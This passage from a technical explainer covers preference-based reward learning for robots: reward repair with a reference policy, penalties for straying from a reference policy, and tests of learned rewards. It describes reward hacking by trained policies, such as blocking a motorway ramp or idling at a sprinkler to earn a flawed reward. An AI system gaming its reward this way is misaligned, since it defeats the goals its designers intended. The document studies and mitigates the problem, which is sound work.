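3. A person or a scripted teacher compares every attempt in one group with every attempt in the other, which makes $k^2$ comparisons.
4. The software trains a new correction network, from random weights, on all the comparisons collected so far.
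5. It adds the new correction to the prior and starts the next round.

The comparisons cover whole attempts, not short segments. (The one exception is a task with attempts of 5,760 steps, which the software cuts into thirds.)

### A loss that prefers to subtract

The combined reward has the same form as in the residual reward model, but the correction minimises a different loss. Let $g(\tau)$ be the discounted sum of the correction over attempt $\tau$. The software sorts the comparisons into a set $\mathcal D^+$, in which the prior ranks the two attempts as the person does, and a set $\mathcal D^-$ with all the rest. The loss is

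$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(r^0+g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal D^+|}\sum_{\mathcal D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal D^-|}\sum_{\mathcal D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2.$$

The first term is the standard cross-entropy loss, which pushes the combined reward to match the person's answers. The second keeps the prior unchanged where it already ranked a pair correctly. The third applies where the prior was wrong, and penalises any change to the reward of the attempt that the person preferred. Lowering the other attempt's reward therefore corrects the ranking with the smallest penalty.

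Suppose the prior gives the path through the cup a score of 5 and the path round it a score of 3, but the person prefers the path round. A third path, which lifts the cube over the cup, has a prior score of 4. The person would like this path best, but nobody has compared it yet. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two compared paths, so three different corrections reduce it equally. The table sets $\lambda_2$ to 10.

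| Correction | Through the cup | Round the cup | Cross-entropy loss | Third term | Path the robot takes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2.13 | 0 | Through the cup |
| Raise the path round by 4 | 5 | 7 | 0.13 | 160 | Round the cup |
| Change both by 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.13 | 40 | Round the cup |
| Lower the path through by 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.13 | 0 | Over the cup |

With the third term, the reward for the path round the cup can rise by at most 0.044, because beyond that the penalty outweighs any possible reduction in the cross-entropy loss. The reward for the path through the cup keeps falling until training stops. The robot therefore tries lifting next, and people can judge in the following round whether that was a good idea. Raising the reward for the path round the cup instead would have made the robot copy the reference policy and never try lifting.

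Subtracting reward suits a prior that rewards some behaviour too highly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect this to be the usual mistake, since it occurs in most known cases of reward hacking. They also construct a case with $n$ possible behaviours in which their method needs one comparison and random pairs need $n/2$ on average. This case favours their method because the prior ranks the best behaviour second. If ten unwanted behaviours ranked above it, the method might have to remove them one round at a time.

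### Why the penalties have to fade

The two extra terms can also block a repair. Suppose one of the reference policy's attempts knocks the cube off the table, and the prior scores it at 1. The person prefers even the path through the cup to this attempt, and the prior also scores that path higher. The comparison therefore goes into $\mathcal D^+$, where the second term resists any change to the path's score, although that score still has to fall below 3.

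Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both weights to 10 divided by the number of comparisons in $\mathcal D^+$. With one comparison of each kind, and the other two attempts held fixed, the weight is 10 and the correction lowers the score of the path through the cup by only 0.04. With a hundred of each, the weight is 0.1 and the correction lowers the score by almost 3, to 2, which puts it between the other two, as the person wanted. As the penalties fade, the correction can eventually raise scores too, which matters if the prior was too harsh. The formula divides by zero if no comparison agrees with the prior, which could easily happen in the first round, so an implementation has to handle that case separately.

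The method can still settle on the second-best path. Suppose a fourth path, sliding the cube along the table's edge, is the best, but the prior scores it at 3.5. The robot lifts the cube, and people prefer that to the reference policy's detour. Because the prior already ranks the two paths that way, the comparisons don't lead the software to change anything, and the robot never tries the edge.

### Four tasks with misleading rewards

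Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested on four simulated tasks that researchers use to study reward hacking, none of which involved a robot arm. Each task had a plausible hand-written reward and a different true reward.

| Task | Written reward | What a policy trained on it does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving automated cars where a ramp joins a motorway | Mean speed of all vehicles | Blocks the ramp so that motorway traffic flows freely | Imitates a few examples of human-like driving |
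| Setting lockdown levels in a pandemic | Health and the economy, without the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real governments |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Mostly the cost of treatment | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few examples from a simple controller |
| Watering nine tomato plants in a grid | Plants that look watered, as all of them do from the sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters three of the plants |

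A scripted teacher answered each comparison according to the true reward. The number of comparisons was small only on some tasks. The last column of the next table is based on three to five seconds per answer, which is how long Christiano's contractors took with much shorter clips.

| Task | Attempts to watch per round | Comparisons per round | After two rounds | Answering time for two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
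| Tomatoes, traffic | 38 | 361 | 722 | 36–60 minutes |
| Insulin | 78 (thirds of attempts) | 1,521 | 3,042 | 2.5–4 hours |
| Pandemic | 158 | 6,241 | 12,482 | 10–17 hours |

Two rounds on the pandemic task take more than twice the 5,000 comparisons in Cao and colleagues' standard schedule. But the pairs are all drawn from the same 158 attempts, so a person with consistent preferences could sort the attempts from best to worst with about a thousand comparisons, and the software could work out the rest.

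The method also trains a new policy in each round, which takes between 100,000 simulated steps for the tomato task and 8 million for the traffic task. This saves human time but uses more simulator time, a tradeoff that would not be worthwhile on a physical robot arm.

### Results against other methods

The comparison included five other methods:

- training on the prior with a penalty for straying from the reference policy, without any comparisons
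- learning a reward from comparisons alone
- learning a reward from comparisons alone, with the same penalty
- the residual reward model
- the residual reward model with the same penalty

After two rounds, reward repair did better than all five other methods on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from comparisons alone. By the end of the budget, it matched or beat every other method on all four tasks. It was also steadier on three of the tasks, while the other methods often got worse after receiving more answers. Steadiness matters because an engineer without the true reward can't tell which round produced the good policy.

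The main results average three runs per method. A later test added six more runs per method, with fewer rounds on every task except the tomato task. Reward repair was then significantly better than each of the other methods at some point in training on three tasks, with traffic again the exception. This standard is lenient when there are many rounds to choose from. But from the second round on, no other method had a higher interquartile mean on any task, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

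The charts make failures look milder than they were because they cut off each run's score at −1 before averaging, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports raw returns for versions of the same four tasks. Most of these versions have better reference policies, and the tomato task uses a different grid. The last column puts the paper's results for the written reward on the charts' scale, without the cut-off.

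| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the written reward | Trained on the true reward | Written reward, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | −41 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | −18 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.5 | −1.3 |

Two perfect traffic runs and one that blocks the ramp average 0.33 on the charts, but would average about −13 without the cut-off. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also plot the uncut returns in an appendix, and these are more useful for judging the worst case.

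### Why the residual reward model stalled

The residual reward model, which did very well on arm tasks, did poorly here. On the tomato task, its first policy heads straight for the sprinkler and passes three plants on the way. All its attempts are versions of this trip, and the better ones water more of those three plants. The correction learns to reward that corner of the grid even more, so the next policy goes there too, and the plants in the top half never appear in a comparison.

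More preference labels don't help, because hardly any pair contrasts going to the sprinkler with staying away from it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the model succeeded on arm tasks because a distance reward at least brings the arm to the object. This seems right, and it would also explain why an incomplete prior can be harmless.

The bound on the correction may have contributed. The test kept the limits of −1 and 1, but on the insulin task the true returns of good and bad treatment differ by about 100 per step. If the written rewards vary as widely, a correction this small cannot outweigh them.

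Learning from comparisons alone failed for another reason. The attempt that visited more tomato plants won every comparison. After 1,800 comparisons, the network still rewarded every step spent at a plant, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The resulting policy stayed at one plant forever, much like the hand hovering over the cube.

### Which part of the method helps

Reward repair changes both the pairs that people see and the loss, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested each change separately. Keeping the reference policy but using the ordinary loss made the results less stable and worse on all four tasks. On the tomato task, people at first nearly always prefer the reference policy's attempts, so the ordinary loss raises the reward for the three plants in those attempts. The robot then goes to those plants and ignores the others, as expected from the cube example.

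Using the new loss in the residual model without comparisons against the reference policy was enough only on the traffic task, so most tasks need both the loss and the comparisons. Each of the two penalty terms matters less on its own, since removing one hurt performance only on the pandemic and insulin tasks.

They also tried spending half of each batch on pairs in which both attempts came from the trained policy. This made the early rounds worse on the tomato and pandemic tasks and the later rounds worse on the insulin task, but the mixture eventually did better on the pandemic task. This makes sense if the reference policy is most useful for finding large faults. Once the trained policy is clearly better than the reference policy, comparing the two does little to show which of the trained policy's own attempts is best.

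### Weak reference policies, noisy answers and harsh priors

Replacing the reference policies with untrained networks, which act more or less at random, hardly changed the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that a reference policy must cover different situations from the robot's policy but doesn't need to perform well, so a suitable one should always be available.

That may be too optimistic for the cube. The written rewards in these tasks lead to behaviour so bad that even random actions can look better. With the cube, though, a person might well prefer an arm that delivers it and knocks over the cup to one that moves randomly and delivers nothing. The answers would then agree with the prior, and the software would not correct the flaw. A useful reference policy has to win at least some comparisons against the flawed behaviour, as the scripted detour would.

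The scripted teacher also made almost no mistakes when one attempt was clearly better. It chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, but with a difference of 10 in return it picks the better attempt 99.995% of the time, and the differences in the traffic and insulin tasks run to thousands. On the tomato task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the teacher less reliable by dividing the differences in return by a constant. Dividing by 1.1 had no effect, but dividing by 2, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 75%, made the results worse. They didn't test a teacher that gets a fixed share of clear cases wrong, the kind that had done the most damage in the arm experiments.

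The teacher also differs from a person in that it discounts rewards by 1% per step, so the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight. On the insulin task, the teacher compares stretches of up to 1,920 steps. The last three quarters of the longest stretches have little effect on its choices, although a person would have watched them.

Three further tests used priors that were meant to be too harsh. On the tomato task, the prior punished visits to three of the nine plants, and the repair still succeeded but needed more comparisons. On the traffic task, the prior left out the reward for speed, and one round was enough to repair it. On the pandemic task, the prior cut the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth. This raises the reward everywhere, so by the paper's definition the prior is another optimistic one and doesn't test the assumption.

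The method didn't reach a near-optimal policy on the tomato task when the prior was a random network. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning from comparisons alone in that case.

### What the proofs cover

The strongest theorem is for a more cautious version of the algorithm, which keeps track of every policy that could still be the best. It sometimes compares the two whose difference is most uncertain, leaving out the reference policy. If the return is a weighted sum of known features, this version's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round. An earlier method has the same guarantee up to a constant factor, so the theorem shows that using a reference policy needn't do much harm, but not that it helps.

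In a test on three tiny random problems, each with six states and four steps, the results matched the predicted growth over 50,000 rounds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to shrink the theory's margin of uncertainty to get this match, because the algorithm never rules out any policy when the margin is too wide.

The four main tasks are too complex for this bookkeeping, so the experiments there always use the reference policy. That version has a weaker guarantee, which is that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This holds because people have already compared the unchanged policy with the reference policy. If it were worse, they would have preferred the reference policy, and the refitted reward would have ranked the trained policy lower and produced a different one.

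The argument holds only if the answers are error-free, the comparisons cover everything either policy might do, and the correction fits every answer. It also assumes that people judge attempts by their regret, while the scripted teacher in the experiments used summed rewards. The guarantee of a policy "at least as good" as the reference policy is very weak when the reference is an untrained network. The trained policies did much better than guaranteed, but the evidence for this is experimental.

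### Staying close to a reference policy

A reference policy can also limit the robot directly, without any comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that people choose a written reward because it makes sense for ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. They therefore call a reward a proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Blocking the ramp is reward hacking because it earns far less true reward than ordinary human driving. The correlation does not hold for this behaviour because human drivers almost never stop on a ramp permanently.

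Their remedy is to train on the written reward minus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour:

$$J(\pi, r^0) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Here $J$ is the policy's average discounted reward, $\sigma$ is the spread of the written reward under the reference policy, and $\mu_\pi$ is the share of time the policy spends on each combination of state and action. The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}} - 1$ over what the trained policy does, so it becomes large when the trained policy often does something the reference policy rarely does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that whenever this objective exceeds the reference policy's score, the true reward has improved as well. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, also explains that a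 weaker correlation calls for a heavier penalty.

We can treat the cube task as a single choice among three outcomes. The hand-written reward is 0 for failing to move the cube, 3 for going round the cup and 5 for going through it. The true reward is the same except that going through the cup is worth 1. The table compares two reference policies.

| Reference policy | $\lambda$ | Objective if the arm always goes round | Objective if it always goes through | Share of cup hits in the best mixture |
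|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 49%, goes round 50%, goes through 1% | 0.40 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 7–8% |
| Fails 98%, goes round 1%, goes through 1% | 0.38 | −0.8 | 1.2 | About 70% |

With the first reference policy, the penalty makes going round more attractive than going through. The best mixture still hits the cup more often than the reference policy did, because the written reward is higher for hitting it. With the second, the penalty is the same for both successful routes because they are equally unlikely under that policy, so the written reward determines which is preferred. The theorem holds in both cases, since the average true reward rises from 1.5 to about 2.9 in the first and from 0.04 to 1.6 in the second. The second case is an improvement only because its reference policy was so poor.

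Measuring the share of time also matters because penalising differences in single choices, as language-model training usually does, can miss slow drift. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. On that task and the pandemic one, penalising differences in choices improved little, if at all, on the reference policy's true reward. The share of time has no simple formula, so the software trains another network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and estimates the divergence from that network's output.

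The penalty scored 0.84 on traffic, 0.86 on insulin, 0.21 on the pandemic and 1.2 on a tomato grid, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 1. These figures use the type and strength of penalty that did best under the true reward, and an engineer wouldn't have the true reward to choose them with.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave this method the same advantage in their tests, but used weaker reference policies on most tasks, and reward repair performed better. Replacing the reference policy with the latest trained policy after each round didn't close the gap. The pandemic task gives the fairest comparison because both groups used the same reference policy. Staying close to that policy gained only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Repairing the reward gained more but required 6,241 comparisons per round, while the penalty required none.

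## Testing the combined reward and the trained robot

Neither a repaired reward nor a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour guarantees a good policy, so an engineer has to test the policy before deciding to stop collecting comparisons. The tests need a measure of success that doesn't come from the prior or the correction. For the cube, someone can count the attempts in which the cube ends within 5 cm of the mark and the cup is still standing. This count gives a robot too little guidance to learn from, but it is enough to judge a finished policy if there are many attempts. After 60 attempts without a knocked cup, the true rate of knocked cups could still be as high as 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such attempts.

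### Three runs at the same budget

To find out what each source contributes, the engineer trains one policy on the prior only, one on comparisons only and one on both. All three get the same number of simulated steps and the same starting positions, and the two that use comparisons get the same number of comparisons. The comparisons-only run should keep PEBBLE's exploration phase, or the test unfairly favours the prior.

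| Prior only | Comparisons only | Both | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Either | Succeeds | The written reward was enough |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds, no sooner | The prior saves nothing |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The robot needs both sources |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails, or succeeds later | The prior does harm, so check its sign and units |

The camera-based tasks of Cao and colleagues belong in the third row, and their negated prior for unlocking a door belongs in the fourth. The conclusion holds only for the number of comparisons tested, because more comparisons can move a task from the third row to the second. It therefore makes sense to test with the number that people will really give.

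Each kind of run also needs several random seeds. A hundred attempts by one policy measure how reliable that policy is, but they are only one sample of what the method produces. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that on several of their tasks, results from different runs split into good and bad groups or included a few extreme values, so one lucky run can be very misleading.

### Agreement on comparisons kept out of training

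The next test measures the share of clip pairs that the combined reward ranks as people do. The engineer records clips of the final policy, asks people to compare them with each other and with clips of other behaviour, and keeps the answers out of training. Clips of the final policy matter most because the correction was fitted mainly to earlier behaviour.

Setting aside a random tenth of the existing comparisons is easier but can make the reward look better than it is. In the tomato task, Hatgis-Kessell's group compared 19 attempts by one policy with 19 by another, for 361 pairs. Almost every attempt in a random test set would also appear in training pairs. Keeping four attempts from each policy out of training gives 16 test pairs with no such overlap and leaves 225 for training. The other 120 pairs each combine a held-out attempt with a training attempt and must be discarded, so collecting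 new comparisons at the end wastes less data.

A robot can behave badly even when the clean agreement score is high. Suppose the combined reward is right everywhere except in the back corner of the table, where it is 0.8 too high at every step, and one clip in a hundred shows the arm in that corner. About 2% of random pairs include such a clip, so agreement is at least 98%. Suppose also that the prior is minus the sum of both distances in meters, with the corner 30 cm from the cube and the cube 40 cm from the mark. An arm that rests in the corner for 50 steps earns $-0.4-0.3+0.8=0.1$ per step, or 5 in total, while pushing the cube to the mark earns about −3. Training searches for the highest reward anywhere, so it can find this error even though the error barely affects agreement, which is averaged over the pairs that people saw.

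Comparing clips of the trained arm resting in the corner with clips of better behavior would expose this error. If all clips have the same length, comparisons would still not reveal a constant added to the reward at every step.

Sometimes the robot fails at the task even though the reward is right. With the negated prior, for example, agreement reached nearly 100% before the arm had learned the task. To check whether the reward is at fault, an engineer can record one good attempt, perhaps by steering the arm by hand, and calculate its return under the combined reward. If the good attempt scores higher than the policy's own attempts, the training algorithm has failed to find it. If it scores lower, the reward is wrong.

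### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A policy trained alongside its reward model may depend on the sequence of rewards it received. To test for this, the engineer freezes the reward model, uses it to train a new policy from random weights, and measures that policy's success. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) made this test its main experiment, whereas earlier papers had covered it only in short sections. It used PEBBLE's training loop without the exploration phase.

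Their experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A scripted teacher answered 2,000 comparisons in 50 batches, and the original policy trained for 1 million to 8 million steps. The number of comparisons stayed the same, so the time between batches grew from 20,000 steps to 160,000. Longer training gave the original policy a higher true return, but new policies trained on its reward did worse. Each setting had ten rewards, with five new policies trained on each.

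McKinney's group suspects that the choice of clips explains this result. With 8 million steps, most comparisons were between two good runs, and few showed the change from stumbling to running. A new policy starts by stumbling, but the reward model was trained on few examples of it. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from stumbling to running.

The problem was easier to see in a grid world where the program earned reward for staying in one half, so the comparisons contained little information about the other half. A single reward network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there. Some retrained policies beat the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every retrained policy did at least as well as the original. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging five cuts the typical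 error by a factor of $\sqrt5$, about 2.2, so a falsely high reward is less likely to exceed the real ones. The original policies did about equally well with one network or five, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the difference.

These are small tasks with simple rewards, and in another grid world longer training didn't hurt the retrained policies. For a robot arm, a distance prior may help because it rewards a new policy for approaching the cube, but the correction could undermine that guidance if it scores clumsy early movements wrongly. Cao's group tested the policies that had trained alongside the reward, so their results don't show whether the prior helps a new one.

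Hatgis-Kessell's group retrained policies on their repaired rewards for the traffic control, pandemic and insulin dosing tasks, with three seeds each. The new policies came close to optimal on all three tasks. The group's method has an advantage here because it trains a new policy in every round, so a reward that only works for the old policy would fail early. The test may also have been easier than McKinney's, because the retrained policies may not have started from random weights. Every policy in the main experiments on these tasks started from the reference policy's weights, and it isn't clear whether the retrained ones did too.

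They also let training run longer than it had during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved for traffic, and it improved for the pandemic. For insulin it held up at first but declined when training ran far past the roughly 1.5 million steps used in each round. A policy that trains longer has more time to exploit errors in the reward that no comparison covered. They recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair, so engineers should record that number with the reward. An engineer who wants a stronger policy can train further, but should save copies along the way and keep measuring success.

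McKinney and colleagues argue that a reward that can't train a new policy was never really learned and only helped to train one policy. If that policy works and nobody will need another, the engineer can keep the policy and discard the reward. Retraining matters when the robot, the table or the training algorithm will change.

### Signs and causes

Researchers can record the prior reward, the correction and the success rate separately during training, and use these records with the tests above to narrow down what has gone wrong.

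| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The prior reward rises but success stays flat | Reward hacking, or an arm stuck at the first step | Watch the clips with the highest prior reward |
| The correction stays at −1 or 1 and still gets comparisons wrong | The prior's scale is too large | Compare the prior's range with 2 |
| Success jumps up and down between reward updates | Too few comparisons, or wrong ones | Ask some questions twice |
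| The old policy works but a new one fails on the same reward | Comparisons show mostly good behaviour | Add clips of clumsy early attempts |
| Success falls late in training | The policy has found an error in the reward | Go back to an earlier copy and compare the two |

A correction at its bound isn't a problem by itself, since a few clear answers can push it there. The warning sign is that it also fails to fit the answers. The current version of Cao's paper includes a safeguard, which divides the prior by its running standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1. For distances spread evenly between 0 and 400 millimetres, the standard deviation is about 115, so the range shrinks from 400 to 3.5. That is far better, but the correction still can't reverse the largest differences. (The paper's main text gives a different formula, which also subtracts the mean and would enlarge a prior with a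 small spread.)

Unstable success is commonly caused by inconsistent answers or too few comparisons, and the two have different remedies. If a person gives a wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, independently each time, two answers to the same question differ with probability $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, so a 10% error rate produces 18% disagreement. If answers rarely change when questions are repeated, collecting more comparisons is the likelier remedy. Hatgis-Kessell's group suspects that comparing whole attempts also contributed to the instability in their own results, because it makes it hard to work out which steps earned the preference.

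### From a scripted teacher to people

A combined reward that passes all these tests with a scripted teacher can still fail with people, who may have different goals, judge clips differently or make different mistakes.

In some pairs, most of Cao's volunteers rejected the higher-scoring clip as clumsy or indirect. The simulator's reward did not penalize clumsiness, so a policy could reach 100% success in simulation and still move in a way that its users dislike.

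People may also judge a short clip by its regret instead of its summed reward, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes. When actions have predictable results, the regret of segment $A$ is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V_*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(A) + V_*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

where $R(A)$ is the summed true reward and $V_*(s)$ is now the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards. Regret is zero if every action was the best available. The paper's example is a car that escapes a crash with a scrape and another that speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. The second has the higher summed reward because the clip ends before the crash.

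The same thing can happen with the cube. Suppose there is no cup, the reward is plain distance, and the hand can move the cube up to 10 cm per step.

| Five-step segment | Summed reward | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cube 40 cm to the mark | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Drags the cube off the mark, 2 cm per step | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

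A scripted teacher that adds up rewards picks the segment that undoes the task, while one that uses regret picks the push, as most people surely would.

To see which model better describes people's preferences, the researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game on a grid. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for a typical answer. Regret predicts people's answers better than summed reward, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

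The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models learned rewards that led to near-optimal policies. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model did so more often than the summed-reward model. But the researchers had added a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch its policy did worse than one that moved at random.

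If actions have predictable results, the two models agree on whole attempts that start in the same state and run until the task ends. This is one reason Hatgis-Kessell's group compares whole attempts. Researchers still disagree about how best to define regret, and the group cites two 2026 papers that measure it against the policy that produced the clips instead of the best policy.

People's mistakes also differ from a program's. If a program flips answers at random, the right answer stays in the majority for every kind of pair, as long as fewer than half are flipped. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) makes the chance of a mistake depend on what the clips show. Suppose the arm hides the cup from the camera in a tenth of the pairs, and people always get those pairs wrong and the rest right. The overall error rate is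 10%, but asking again gives the same wrong answers, and more comparisons only make the reward model more confident in them.

They simulated several such patterns on three walking and running robots, using *RIME*, which filters out suspicious answers. With 10% of answers wrong, the patterned mistakes led to a lower final return than random flips in 83% of cases, although the margins of error were wide because each case had only five runs. Mistakes on pairs the reward model was already unsure about could be especially harmful. On HalfCheetah with 30% of answers wrong, they cut the return to 182, compared with 473 for random flips. Methods without a filter often did better than *RIME*, so adding a filter isn't a reliable fix.

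Other error patterns do less damage than random flips. When a small vision-language model was used to teach a cart to balance a pole, it got 46% of its answers wrong, mostly on pairs of similar images. The policy still reached a return of −201, whereas the same rate of random flips gave −2,237, so the error rate alone doesn't predict the damage. Li and colleagues leave studies with people to future work, so nobody knows yet which of these patterns human mistakes resemble.

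The last test therefore needs people who gave none of the training comparisons. They can watch pairs of whole attempts from the same starting position, one by the final policy and one by the policy trained on the prior alone. They shouldn't know which is which or see any scores. If they prefer the final policy in 40 of 50 separate pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 67% to 89%. A second camera angle helps catch faults that everyone missed from the first.
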